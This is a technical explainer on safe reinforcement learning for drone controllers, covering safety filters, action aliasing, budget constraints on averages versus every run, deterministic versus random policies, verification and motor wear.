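A *safety filter* checks each command after the policy has drawn it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse filters that send a safe command on unchanged and replace an unsafe one with the closest safe command:

filtered command = the safe command v that minimises (v − u)²,

where u is the command that the policy drew. A command counts as safe only if, after it, the controller can still obey the safety limits at every later step. A drone heading for a wall at high speed may therefore have to brake long before it is close. The guarantee depends on the filter's model of the drone and on its limits for the gusts.

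Action noise can make a filter intervene, and shift the drone's average behaviour, even where the mean command is safe. Suppose a policy draws commands from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, in a state where any command above 0.20 is unsafe. The filter reduces 31 per cent of the draws to exactly 0.20, which lowers the average command from 0.10 to 0.06. Without noise, the policy would send 0.10 every time and the filter would never act.

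Filters also make some learning signals disappear. Commands of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0.20 and earn the same return, so nothing in the reward tells the policy that 0.3 was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Its effect depends on how the designer includes the filter in training:

- If the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, its critic has to learn that all commands above 0.20 have the same value.
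- If the algorithm treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, it differentiates through the filter. Above 0.20 the output doesn't change with the input, so the gradient is zero.

Aliasing did more damage in the second case. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which pushes the policy back towards safe commands. Markgraf and colleagues cite quadrotor hardware experiments in which proportional penalties again worked well. With a suitable remedy, treating the filter as part of the policy matched or outperformed the other approach across a range of tasks.

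Random draws can help a policy escape this problem during training. If the policy's mean is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 0.20, about 31 per cent of its draws fall below 0.20 and show how safe commands differ in value. A policy that always proposed 0.30 would not get this information.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and operated with the same safety filter on every action can still reach the best performance that the safety limits allow. This makes sense if the filter blocks only commands that a safe controller could never use. In practice, as Markgraf and colleagues note, designers often replace the true set of safe commands with a simpler set inside it. On a drone, such a filter may block some good commands that are safe.

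*FAITH* (2026) learns the filter as well. PPO trains a policy on the task reward alone, while a separate critic and a backup controller train the filter. PPO calculates its updates from the probability of the action the policy proposed and the return that followed the corrected action, so the policy can adapt to the filter's corrections. A learned filter only approximates the true set of safe actions, whereas a perfect filter would project exactly onto it.

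Operators who switch off a policy's noise should leave its safety filter on. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the safety guarantee covers only the filtered action, not the policy alone. If the filter always corrected a command of 0.9 during training, the policy may still propose 0.9 afterwards. To make the policy safer before any filter acts, the paper's method alternates between training steps for the task and steps that move the policy towards the corrected actions. The paper tests this method on simulated autonomous racing.

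### Limits on the average and limits on every run

Randomness can look better than it is when a safety limit applies only to an average. Suppose action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. Always taking A exceeds the limit, so the best deterministic policy is to take B. A policy that takes A with probability p has an expected reward and an expected cost both equal to p, so the best it can do within the limit is an expected reward of 0.5, at p = 0.5. It still incurs a cost of 1 whenever it takes A.

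The mixture meets the budget, but half of its draws incur the full cost of 1. This may be acceptable if the cost is battery charge and the operator cares about the average over many flights, but if the cost is a collision, half the flights end in a collision.

Switching off the randomness can also push the cost over its budget. If the budget is 0.55 and training settles on taking A 55 per cent of the time, the most probable action is A, and always taking it has a cost of 1. When the randomness is small noise around a continuous command, the bound for C-PG limits the change from removing it, so this can't happen in the same way.

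Now suppose the drone makes 100 such choices in a flight and has a total budget of 50. If it flips a fair coin each time, its expected cost is exactly 50, but it exceeds the budget on about 46 per cent of flights. Keeping count of what it has spent helps the drone more than randomness does, because it can then alternate between B and A, spending exactly 50 and earning 50 on every flight. To exceed the budget on fewer than one flight in 1,000, a memoryless random policy would have to take A only about 35 per cent of the time, and would earn about 35 on average.

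McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study controllers that must never exceed a budget. They prove that a deterministic policy can be optimal if it tracks how much of the budget it has used. The controller needs that total because the best route from the same position can depend on the battery. It may be a fast route when the battery is full and one that uses less energy when the battery is nearly empty.

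A limit that applies at every moment can be stricter than a limit on each run's final total. A drone with 50 units of charge can't use 60 and then recover 20 from a charging pad, even though its net use would be 40. A limit on the average across flights is looser still, because some flights can exceed the limit if others use less.

| What must stay within the budget | Can a coin toss at every choice be the best policy? |
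|---|---|
| The average over flights | Yes, if the controller can't keep count |
| The total of every flight | No, if some sequences of tosses would exceed it |
| The running total at every moment | No, if some sequences of tosses would exceed it |

Finding the best policy for a hard budget can take far more computation. McMahan and Zhu prove that even finding a reasonable approximation is NP-hard in general. Their method lets the policy exceed the budget by a small, adjustable amount, which makes it efficient if no single cost is too large. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that computes near-optimal deterministic policies for all three kinds of limit. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Designers who need predictable behaviour therefore don't have to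 accept a random policy just because the problem has a budget.

Learning such a policy by trial and error is harder than computing it from a known model. Montenegro and colleagues describe D-PGPD, a 2025 method by Rozada and others that directly learns a deterministic policy for continuous commands and a single constraint. Without a model, the number of trial runs D-PGPD needs grows as 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many runs. With C-PG, if the noise is switched off at the end, halving the error takes 64 to 256 times as many, depending on the problem and ignoring a slowly growing factor. In a simulated robot-steering task, C-PG learned faster and kept to the constraint better than a version of D-PGPD. Switching off C-PG's noise reduced the violations further.

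### Safety while the controller is still learning

A guarantee for the finished policy doesn't protect the machine during training. C-PG's guarantee applies to the last policy it produces, and earlier ones may exceed the budget. The Swimmer experiment used 300,000 runs of 100 steps for each setting, or 30 million steps. Over that many steps, Gaussian noise on a single command would exceed 4σ about 1,900 times and 5σ about 17 times. Such extremes do no damage in a simulator, but they could destroy a real drone.

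Adding noise to the policy's parameters once per run avoids sudden jumps between commands. But if the draw produces a bad policy, the drone follows it for the whole flight. D-PGPD avoids both problems by adding no noise and relying on randomness in the environment to vary its experience. Montenegro and colleagues warn that this may not provide enough exploration.

A filter based on a reliable model can protect a real machine during training, starting with the first flight, because it also corrects exploratory commands. A learned filter can't do this until it has been trained to identify dangerous actions. *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences in its training data so that further training doesn't erase what the filter learned from them. A designer who uses this approach needs a safe place to collect these experiences, such as a simulator.

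### Reproducing and verifying behaviour

Random actions make a controller's behaviour harder to reproduce. In the Atari study, the deterministic agents won all 500 of their Pong games with the maximum score of 21. At T = 1 the lowest score was 14, and at T = 2 some games ended at −19. The abstract reports that instability in Pong, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose from 0 to 2.90. That figure exaggerates the effect because it comes from a rule with a mean score of only 2.8. At T = 1 the same measure was 0.03.

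If an operator records a random controller's random numbers along with its sensor readings, engineers can replay every decision exactly. This helps them investigate a crash, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests they need before flight. In a simulator without noise, one run shows what a deterministic controller will do from a given start. For a random controller, it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 would fail. A deterministic controller also needs repeated tests if the simulator includes random gusts.

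To verify a controller, an engineer tries to prove that the drone will stay within a safe region under any gusts within stated limits. In the one-dimensional example, suppose no gust moves the drone by more than 0.6 metres. If the controller always cancels its current error, the drone stays within 0.6 metres of the target. Action noise of up to 0.4 metres widens this bound to 1.0 metre, which the engineer can still prove. With Gaussian action noise, the engineer can prove only that the drone will probably stay within some distance for some length of time. The engineer can also get a firm guarantee by verifying a filter instead of the policy.

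### Wear on the motors

Independent noise keeps changing a motor's command even when the drone has nothing to correct. If the noise in each command has standard deviation σ, successive commands differ by about 1.13σ on average. The usual entropy target for a drone with four rotors corresponds to σ ≈ 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. At 50 commands a second, each rotor's command would change by a total of about 5 units every second while the drone hovers in still air. Over an hour, that adds up to about 9,000 sweeps across the full range.

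A motor can't follow all of these changes, but its controller still reacts to them, which wastes energy and adds to the strain on the parts. Noise that changes slowly, such as the red noise that López and Cruz recommend, is gentler on the motor, though they measured the commands sent during training rather than the wear on a real robot. Switching off the noise after training removes this source of wear. The motors then respond only to the drone's measured state, including any sensor errors.
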